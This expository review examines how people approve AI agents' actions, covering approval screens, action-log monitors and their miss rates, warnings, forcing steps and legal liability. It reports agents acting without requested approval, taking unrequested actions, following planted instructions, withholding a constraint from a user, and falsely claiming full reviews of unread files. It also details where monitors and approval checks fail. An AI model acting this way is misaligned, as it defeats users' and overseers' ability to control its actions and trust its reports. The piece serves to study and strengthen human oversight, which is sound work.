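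Even users who choose to approve each action may not be asked every time. The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", but when Michael and Roesner selected it for email drafts, the chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user with this setting would reasonably assume that the chatbot always asks before acting.

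Users can also misjudge how long an approval lasts, so the screen should show when a permission ends as well as what it allows. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files, to withdraw a session's access to a folder after granting it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session still had it when reopened, contrary to the app's notice.

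Approval requests vary widely in how much information they give. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products paused for approval. The barest prompts read "Allow this action?" and gave no context. Many others showed the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most people can't. A few explained the risk or showed exactly what would change in a file. Products gave the most information for file edits and whole plans, and the least for single commands, which make up most requests.

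### Accurate requests that hide the risk

More detail about the next step is not always enough, because the risk may come from earlier steps. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the request to send report.csv to the auditor looks harmless, but the file holds raw invoice rows, and the user had told the agent to send only summary totals.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending money to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, so a screen that highlights the recipient can reveal it. The same screen would make the invoice request look safer, because the auditor is an approved recipient.

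Plain language doesn't solve this problem either. In the experiment on user-written permission rules, one group set rules for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that 148 of this group's overreaching actions, about 60%, went ahead, and that participants had personally approved 133 of them. The categories were easy to understand, but three of the four included both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it. People therefore couldn't tell from a category such as "send or publish information" whether an action was part of the task.

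A request can also omit something the agent has already worked out. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) compares two versions of a customer-service agent handling a return and a cancellation. One told the user about a constraint on the cancellation, and the user decided not to cancel. The other noted the relevant context in its private reasoning but didn't mention the constraint when it asked the user to confirm the reason for cancelling, and the user went ahead with the cancellation.

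### Four principles and where the text comes from

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen to make cumulative violations visible. It follows four principles:

- Repeat the user's original instruction word for word, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, and check them again if anything changes after approval.
- State the combined consequence of this action and the earlier ones.
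- Link every claim to the recorded events that support it, and show where evidence is missing.

In the invoice example, the screen quotes the "summary totals only" instruction and lists the pending transfer. Just above the buttons, it shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would give it to the auditor. The user can open the two recorded events that this statement is based on. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

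Following the same principles, a screen for the anticoagulant order could show the order for 60 mg of edoxaban a day, starting tonight, beside the dosing rule. Below that, it would say that the dose relies on a kidney result from eight months ago and that the patient has since started a diuretic, with links to the laboratory page and the prescription. If the screen gave the chance that the dose was right, it should also give the chance that the dose was wrong, since stating only one can sway the decision.

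Hossain and colleagues' screen takes its text from an action log because an agent that has followed planted instructions might also describe its work misleadingly. Agents' reports can also be wrong without any attack. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. If an approval screen repeated such a report, the approver would have no reason to suspect that the agent had skipped a file.

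To produce the consequence statement, separate software records each action the agent takes and its effects. When the agent creates a file, the software adds the origins of everything the agent used to make it to the file's history. If report.csv draws on a file that draws on the raw invoices, the raw invoices stay in its history however many times the agent copies or renames it. Before the agent sends anything, a monitor compares this history with the user's instruction.

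Knowing what data a file came from isn't always enough to tell whether the file is allowed. A legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw invoices, since the agent has to add them up. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file as well as what it used. The statement should also be specific enough to fit only the forbidden file, such as "contains 212 individual invoice rows", because "built from raw invoice rows" could describe the file of totals too.

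A log also can't confirm everything an approver might want to know. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from coding agents' reports, 32% were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A log can show whether the agent ran a test, but it may not show whether the bug is gone. The screen should either attribute such a claim to the agent or show the result of a check.

### The experiment with four screens

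Hossain and colleagues tested their screen against three others in the experiment with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
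| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of malicious requests fell by about 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Most of this drop, 22.5 points, came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so the remaining 8.3 points apparently came from organizing those facts better.

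That smaller benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points in unsafe approvals. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the organized screen saved time compared with the log, about five seconds per decision, is slightly stronger, but that interval only just excludes zero. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

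The organized screen showed no benefit when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these malicious requests with the organized screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest showing the path step by step or as a small diagram. With only 30 decisions per screen, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

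Better screens also take longer to review and may lead people to refuse more legitimate work. A person who reviewed 100 requests a day at the median times would spend about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the organized screen. If 100 of 10,000 requests were malicious and error rates were the same as in the experiment, the organized screen would stop about 31 more malicious requests than the short description, but people would refuse about 580 more harmless ones. The difference in harmless refusals could be due to chance, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Either way, the organized screen makes more sense for sending data outside a company than for listing the files in a folder.

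### When the monitor misses something

The consequence statements in this experiment were all correct. In real use, the monitor has to find the consequence first, and an approver who sees nothing alarming may assume the request is safe. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues ran the monitor on 120 requests that broke the user's instructions and 120 that didn't.

| | Monitor gave an alert | Monitor returned "unknown" | Monitor found no problem |
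|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| Permitted requests | 5 | 2 | 113 |

The monitor returns "unknown" for actions whose history it can't trace. If it marked them as safe instead, the number of forbidden requests with a clean result would almost double, from 7 to 13. It was better at detecting local violations (38 of 40) than cumulative ones (69 of 80), which people also find hard to see. With incomplete records, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

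By a rough calculation, the organized screen does worse than the plain log once the monitor misses more than about 13% of violations. This assumes that people approve 24.2% of the violations the monitor finds and 85.8% of those it misses, because a missed violation looks like a harmless request. The assumption is pessimistic, since the organized screen also shows the history and some people would read it. Gaps in the records would also make the log less useful. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to show people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how often they notice.

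Blocking every action marked "unknown" stops legitimate work. When records were incomplete, this policy cut the share of harmless tasks that one agent finished to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The word "unknown" alone gives an approver little to act on, but one who reads "The monitor has no record of how the agent made this file" knows to open the file before sending it. Their experiment didn't measure how people respond to such labels, and people who saw them often might start approving the actions by habit.

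Studies of other warning systems suggest that people take a missing warning as a sign of safety. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people who had seen AI-image labels on some posts were more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled AI images. They used the labels to judge whether a post's claim was true, although the labels described only how the image was made.

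*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same effect with a browser tool that checks chatbot answers for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. The tool puts a yellow or red label under suspect answers and a green "No issues detected" label under the rest. Forty-five people used chatbots for a week without seeing the labels and then for a week with them. One participant said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That comfort may be misplaced, because in earlier tests the tool matched the researchers' judgment of whether a conversation had a problem only 75% of the time.

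Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. They challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source after 8.7% of flagged answers when the labels were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported doing less of other kinds of checking in the second week, such as looking for alternative viewpoints. The study had no comparison group, so the drop may reflect what they were using chatbots for. But one participant said they sometimes didn't think to check when using chatbots without the tool.

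A green label can reassure people about things the monitor never checked, just as green ticks seemed to raise people's confidence in an agent's wrong answers. A more informative label would list what the monitor had and hadn't checked. For the invoice file, it might read "Recipient approved. Contents not checked."

### Warnings that people notice

Many AI products carry a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. Such notices may change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had been instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong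 slightly lowered their trust in it, but had little or no effect on how convinced they were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels could give a false sense of protection. The participants were seeking advice about a quarrel, not approving an agent's actions, but like approvers they had to apply a general warning to a particular answer.

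*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people working with agents. Each participant did three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. In every task, the agent misled them in some way. Each participant had one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious.

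Only 8.6% of people shown the opening notice spotted anything unusual, compared with 20.0% of those shown the reminder and 25.0% of those shown the alert. Just 2.7% of people shown the notice could describe what was wrong, compared with 17.2% of those shown the alert. Only about 24% recalled seeing the opening notice.

These figures are approximate. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The study counted people who were "unsure" as having noticed something. Since every task contained a problem, it can't show how often the warnings made people suspicious of good work. An alert can appear at the right moment only if software has detected the problem, and Hossain and colleagues' monitor has the same difficulty.

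The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. When it replaced the opening notice, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9% to 15% for email. People can see an odd spelling by reading the letter, but to check a fare they have to look it up elsewhere. An alert about a fare would probably work better if it showed the original price next to the agent's figure.

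People with advanced computing skills noticed problems slightly less often than others with each of the three kinds of warning (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice, for example). Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the output's quality and take the agent's process for granted, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed problems more often (23% against 7%), but they rated their trust after the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust.

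Participants who missed the problems often reported trusting AI more after the study, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. They took these warnings as a sign that the system was well designed. One IT professional who had noticed nothing wrong said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

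## When and how the approver should be asked to judge

Even a well-designed screen does little for an approver who doesn't think about what it shows. Designers can encourage more thought by changing the approval procedure, for instance by asking the doctor to choose a dose before showing the draft, or by asking the doctor to judge fewer orders so that each gets more attention. These changes have drawbacks, and researchers have tested most of them only briefly.

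### Judging before seeing the advice

If doctors have to enter a dose before seeing the software's draft, they must work out an answer instead of just checking one, which gives them a reason to open the laboratory page. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt quick, habitual judgement and make the person think. Checklists in medicine and aviation have the same purpose.

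*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some rounds, participants saw the suggestion at once. In others, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

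| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but these people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain from the meals where it was wrong. The three steps had similar effects, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

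People found the forcing steps more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The steps also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Doctors in one trial did no better when they judged cases before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. The AI analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticized each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due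 to chance. With conventional resources alone, doctors averaged 75%.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who followed it more closely would tend to do better. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, and judging first is meant to help mainly when the advice is wrong.

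People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, as Küper and colleagues' dermatologists were. Doctors were more willing to change their answers in Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Five junior endocrinologists diagnosed 82 difficult cases, then reviewed the output of an AI agent that searches the medical literature. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the agent's, they corrected it 35 to 47% of the time, perhaps because they could check the published evidence. Other doctors used the agent from the start, but the groups differed in seniority, so the study can't separate the effect of when doctors used the agent from the effect of experience.

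### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

An AI's second opinion is worth less if the AI has already read the first one. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's diagnoses and the AI's supposedly independent list. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses were on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who sees their own diagnoses repeated may take the overlap as confirmation.

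In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated exchanges about 61 published cases with 21 versions of eight models, all told to do their own analysis. The models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when they also read an expert's reasoning that included it, and 5.4 points less often on average when they read reasoning that left it out. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions and ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

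Some models also repeated dangerous next steps from the mistaken reasoning. The average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32% to 5% after running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested.

A simpler precaution is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's. The doctor can also judge before seeing the AI's answer, and the software can then reveal both answers together.

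Hospitals could also show AI advice only to doctors who are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve performance on average, although the AI alone outperformed 78% of them. The assistance worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the research group, proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its advice on the rest only to doctors who are unsure. This would save doctors' attention, but a doctor who is confidently wrong, such as one who is sure that 60 mg is the right dose, would never see the advice.

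### When a request is worth making

Software agents raise the question of whether to ask at all. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the approver's catch rate. Asking prevents an average loss of p·c·L. It also takes time worth t, and the approver sometimes refuses a harmless action. If f is the chance of such a refusal and V is the value of the action, asking is better than letting the action run when:

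p·c·L > t + (1 − p)·f·V

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $10,000 and a harmless one is worth $5. A developer paid $100 an hour spends 30 seconds on each request, which costs $0.83. The developer also wrongly refuses 8% of harmless requests, about the same as people with the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Asking for approval therefore costs an average of $1.23 per action in time and wrongly refused actions. It prevents an average loss of $1.36 at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but only $0.50 at 5%, the rate after 50 or more prompts. The inputs other than the catch rates are assumptions.

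This rule compares asking only with letting the action run. In this example, running the action brings about $5 of value and an average loss of $10, so forbidding it would be better than either:

| Policy | Average result per action |
|---|---|
| Let it run | −$5.0 |
| Ask, with a 5% catch rate | −$5.7 |
| Ask, with a 13.6% catch rate | −$4.9 |
| Forbid it | $0 |
| Ask, with Hossain and colleagues' organized screen | +$0.9 |

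The last row uses that screen's catch rate (75.8%), wrongful refusal rate (14.2%) and median decision time (33 seconds). The row is optimistic, because participants made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were malicious. But it shows that a better screen can make it worthwhile to allow an action that would otherwise have to be forbidden.

For a rare harm, asking can beat both alternatives only if c is greater than about f + t/V. This means the approver has to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, by enough to make up for the time spent. With the conventional prompt's figures, c would have to be above about 25%, but it is 13.6%, so asking is never the best policy, however likely or severe the harm is.

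Reducing the harm may cost less than asking about it. If an automatic backup cut the loss from $10,000 to $100, the average loss would be 10 cents and the agent could proceed without asking. A classifier that blocked 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its experiment, would cut the average loss to about $1.10. Asking about the remaining actions would then prevent an average loss of only about 6 cents per action, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

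Claude Code now works roughly this way. The classifier reviews each action, and the software returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For such changes, L can be large enough to justify asking for approval even after the classifier has checked the action.

The rule also treats requests as independent. If each request makes the approver a little less attentive to the next, the full burden of a request is greater than t, and removing low-risk requests could raise the catch rate for the others.

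### Checks during a long task

An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time will complete eight steps without an error only about 34% of the time. Many agents still ask the user to check only the final result.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time a task takes. They had watched eight people use agents. The users commonly looked at the result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

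The model estimates the time for each of these stages. If the last check was after step i and each step is right with probability q, the chance that the first error occurs at step m is:

q^(m − i − 1) × (1 − q)

For each possible position of the next check, the model weights the time needed to find and repair an error at each step by this probability. It then adds the time for the check and the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time. Frequent checks waste time when the agent is accurate, while rare checks make errors take longer to find and require more work to be redone.

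Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single final check in a test with 48 people, using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

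The model counts only time. In terms of the earlier rule, it assumes that c is 100% and that L is the time needed to redo the work. Neither assumption is safe in general. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. In the main test, six of each person's seven runs contained an error, so participants had good reason to look closely. If an accurate agent were about to permanently delete a folder, the model might not schedule a check. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

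### Rules set in advance

Users can avoid repeated approval requests by deciding once what an agent may do. A "never" rule doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when the agent acts. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared such rules with two alternatives. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

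One group of participants approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four categories of action.

| | Decided every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
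| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points in the original random sample. The rules group also took less time, but that difference could be due to chance.

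Most of the rules were "ask", so they rarely determined whether an action went ahead. Of the group's 245 unrequested actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The participants had to decide on the other 199 and approved 133 of them, so 148 went ahead in total.

It is unclear why people who had set rules approved more when asked. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw requests in it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But it can't explain all of it. In the rules group, 31 of 35 people saw a request to add $12 of travel insurance, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among people who decided every action. People may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment didn't test this.

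Decisive rules can fail by being too broad. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow every command. Many more allow anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data. The classifier mode ignores these broad rules.

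Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient after repeated approvals. But Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approvals may only show that the user was tired. A safer proposal would state what the rule would permit, including cases the user hasn't seen yet.

### Planted errors

Organizations can check whether approvers are paying attention by planting errors for them to find. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output and treating missed errors as a sign that the approver needs a break, a different task or more training.

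Planted errors could also sustain attention by giving approvers something to catch more often. If a developer sees a real danger only once every ten working days, adding one planted request a day would give them something to catch about 11 times as often. The developer would also find out straight away if they missed a planted request.

Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure attention, not to improve it. The closest evidence of improvement comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed more hidden flaws after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of that gain.

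A manager would need many planted errors to judge one approver, because someone who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%. The errors also have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot the fakes. The software must stop a planted order from taking effect if the approver signs it, which is easy with a fake command but needs more care with a drug order in a real patient's chart. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

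### Second reviewers and assigned critics

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers notice different things. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they catch about 25%. If they skim in the same way, they catch little more than one person would and spend twice as much time in total. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approval.

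An organization could instead assign a person or an AI to argue against each proposal, so that the approver sees at least one objection. The evidence that this helps is weak. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments for and against an answer had a small benefit that could have been due to chance. Everett and colleagues' system criticized the doctors' diagnoses, but no group used the system without the criticism, so its effect can't be separated from the rest of the system's.

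An AI critic might also back down too easily. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians disputed diagnoses made by AI models. Some models gave in readily and others hardly changed their answers, but even the more resistant ones had trouble with misleading arguments.

A critic's objections, like a model's stated uncertainty, have to be specific to be useful. People will soon ignore a critic that objects to everything.

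### Stating the risk in one's own words

The software could also prompt the approver to write down the main risk before signing. A doctor who has read only the drug and the dose would struggle to write "she may bleed if her kidneys have got worse since the last test". The hospital would also have a record of what the doctor understood, which a click doesn't provide. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar prompts for high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

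The direct evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong is weaker than it may seem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits earlier research with showing this effect. The research it cites appears to be Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which didn't ask people to consider why the advice might be wrong, only to answer before seeing it, wait for it or request it.

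Writing a sentence takes longer than clicking, and people who have to write one 50 times a day will probably start pasting "risk of bleeding" into every box. They could also ask an AI to write the sentence. Hospitals would do better to require one only for orders where an error could cause serious harm, and to check some of the answers.

### Whether approvers keep the skill to judge

All of these procedures rely on approvers who can recognize a bad proposal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes this ability. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to step in when it fails, which is often when the work is hardest. A doctor who has approved AI-drafted doses for years may no longer think to ask about a new diuretic.

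Mitchell and colleagues add that approver fatigue could make future agents worse. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, tired approvers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Future agents would then produce more of these summaries, making careless approval even easier.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own accounts of declining attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The study recorded brain activity while people were using the model, so the results may show less effort at the time rather than a lasting loss of skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern that trainees may never learn to generate diagnoses themselves, but it relies partly on opinion pieces and surveys.

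Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that people must authorize while the work is under way. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, compulsory breaks, training in how AI systems fail, and removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. The paper doesn't test any of them. Experiments on the procedures described above have been far too short to detect a gradual loss of skill:

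| Procedure | Experiment | Time each person spent |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting advice | Buçinca and colleagues | About 15 minutes |
| Judging before or after the AI | Everett and colleagues | Up to an hour |
| Scheduled checks during a task | Zhou and colleagues | Less than an hour |
| Rules set in advance | Yan | About 11 minutes |

Such short experiments also can't show whether a procedure keeps working once it becomes routine. People may think carefully the first few times software asks for their own answer, then start entering whatever they expect the AI to recommend.

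Making doctors regularly work without AI on real patients could lead to worse decisions in the meantime, since doctors in Everett and colleagues' study scored 7 to 10 points lower without it. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on past cases with known outcomes, though they would have to set aside time for it.

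## Legal duties and blame when the approver did not know

When an approval leads to harm, a court may have to decide whether the approver is to blame, which often depends on what the approver knew. If an AI advisor hid the risk, the approver may have a good defence, even if a more careful person would have found it.

### Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Legal systems define knowledge, recklessness and negligence differently. Coco (2023) compares several definitions in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A reckless person accepts that harm might follow without being certain that it will. Negligence doesn't require awareness.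 In English criminal law, people are negligent if they take an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have avoided. The US Model Penal Code sets a higher bar by requiring that the failure to notice the risk be a gross departure from reasonable care.

| State of mind | What a court asks | A matching approval in the anticoagulant case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did the doctor know the dose was wrong? | The doctor knows that the patient's clearance is now 41 and signs for 60 mg |
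| Recklessness | Did the doctor know it might be wrong and take the risk without good reason? | The doctor sees that the kidney test is eight months old and signs to save time |
| Negligence | Should the doctor have realized it might be wrong? | The doctor never looks at the date |

If an advisor leaves out the date, an approval that would have been reckless can therefore become merely negligent, or involve no fault. This matters most in criminal cases, since serious crimes usually require knowledge or recklessness, while a patient suing for compensation usually has to prove only negligence.

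By contrast, if a clear warning just above the button states the age of the test, a prosecutor can use it as evidence that the doctor knew. An organization that worries mainly about liability may therefore prefer a vaguer screen. Some legal systems limit this tactic by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they realize that a fact is very probably true and avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing. Coco reports a proposal to read the Rome Statute this way, but no ICC judgment had adopted it by 2023.

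### Mistaken attacks and the law of war

In March 2003, a US Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system and fired, killing the aircraft's two crew members. Coco asks whether the operators would have been guilty of a war crime if the aircraft had been civilian.

Under the Rome Statute, operators who attack civilians because a machine wrongly identified them as military targets probably would not be criminally liable. To prove the crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must show that the attackers meant to attack civilians and knew that their targets were civilians. Operators who believed the machine's identification did not know this. Their mistake has to be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. The crime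 of causing excessive civilian harm is also hard to prove, because the attacker must have judged that the expected harm was excessive. An operator who relied on software that failed to detect nearby civilians would not have made that judgement.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Coco thinks this standard could cover operators who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful, but not those who had no reason to doubt it.

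An approver's knowledge of a system's general error rate could decide a case. According to +972's sources, Israeli officers knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. If so, an officer who approved a target without a real check knew that the man might be a civilian, but did not know that he was one. That might count as recklessness, but it would fall short of the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires.

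Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the law already leaves the same gap when people fight without AI. A soldier who kills a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade isn't guilty of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. For Heller, the gap is a reason to reject autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do. He adds that involving many people can make it easier to find someone responsible. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, the programmer who tested it may have known about the flaw even if the officer who launched it did not.

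Heller's comparison depends on whether "more often" refers to the rate of errors or their number. If a system halved the error rate but let an army attack ten times as many targets, there would be five times as many mistakes for which nobody was accountable.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo agrees that there is an accountability gap for autonomous weapon systems (AWS) but disputes that it is inevitable. The gap persists partly because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly to punish intended harm, and partly because governments have lacked the will to deal with unintended harm. Bo also objects to comparing human errors with machine errors, because most armies use humans and machines together. An analyst may trust a list of targets that software produced from human assumptions, such as that people who often change their phone numbers are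 likely to be fighters. Everyone involved in the resulting attack can then believe that someone else made the mistake.

Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to whether people could have foreseen the risk. When Bo wrote, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers Bo without returning to the accountability gap. He argues that automation bias is a problem only when the machine's advice is wrong, and that when the advice is right, the danger is that a person will reject it. He concludes that people should be in the loop only if the weapons can't be trusted. But most systems are right about some targets and wrong about others, and Heller's rule doesn't settle whether a human check on such a system is worthwhile.

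### Proposals to close the gap

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider allowing people to be convicted of crimes committed with automated weapons on proof of negligence alone, or even without proof of fault. Sentences would be lower than for intentional crimes. Operators might then check more carefully. Some early experiments found that holding people accountable reduced automation bias, but Coco acknowledges that this finding is disputed.

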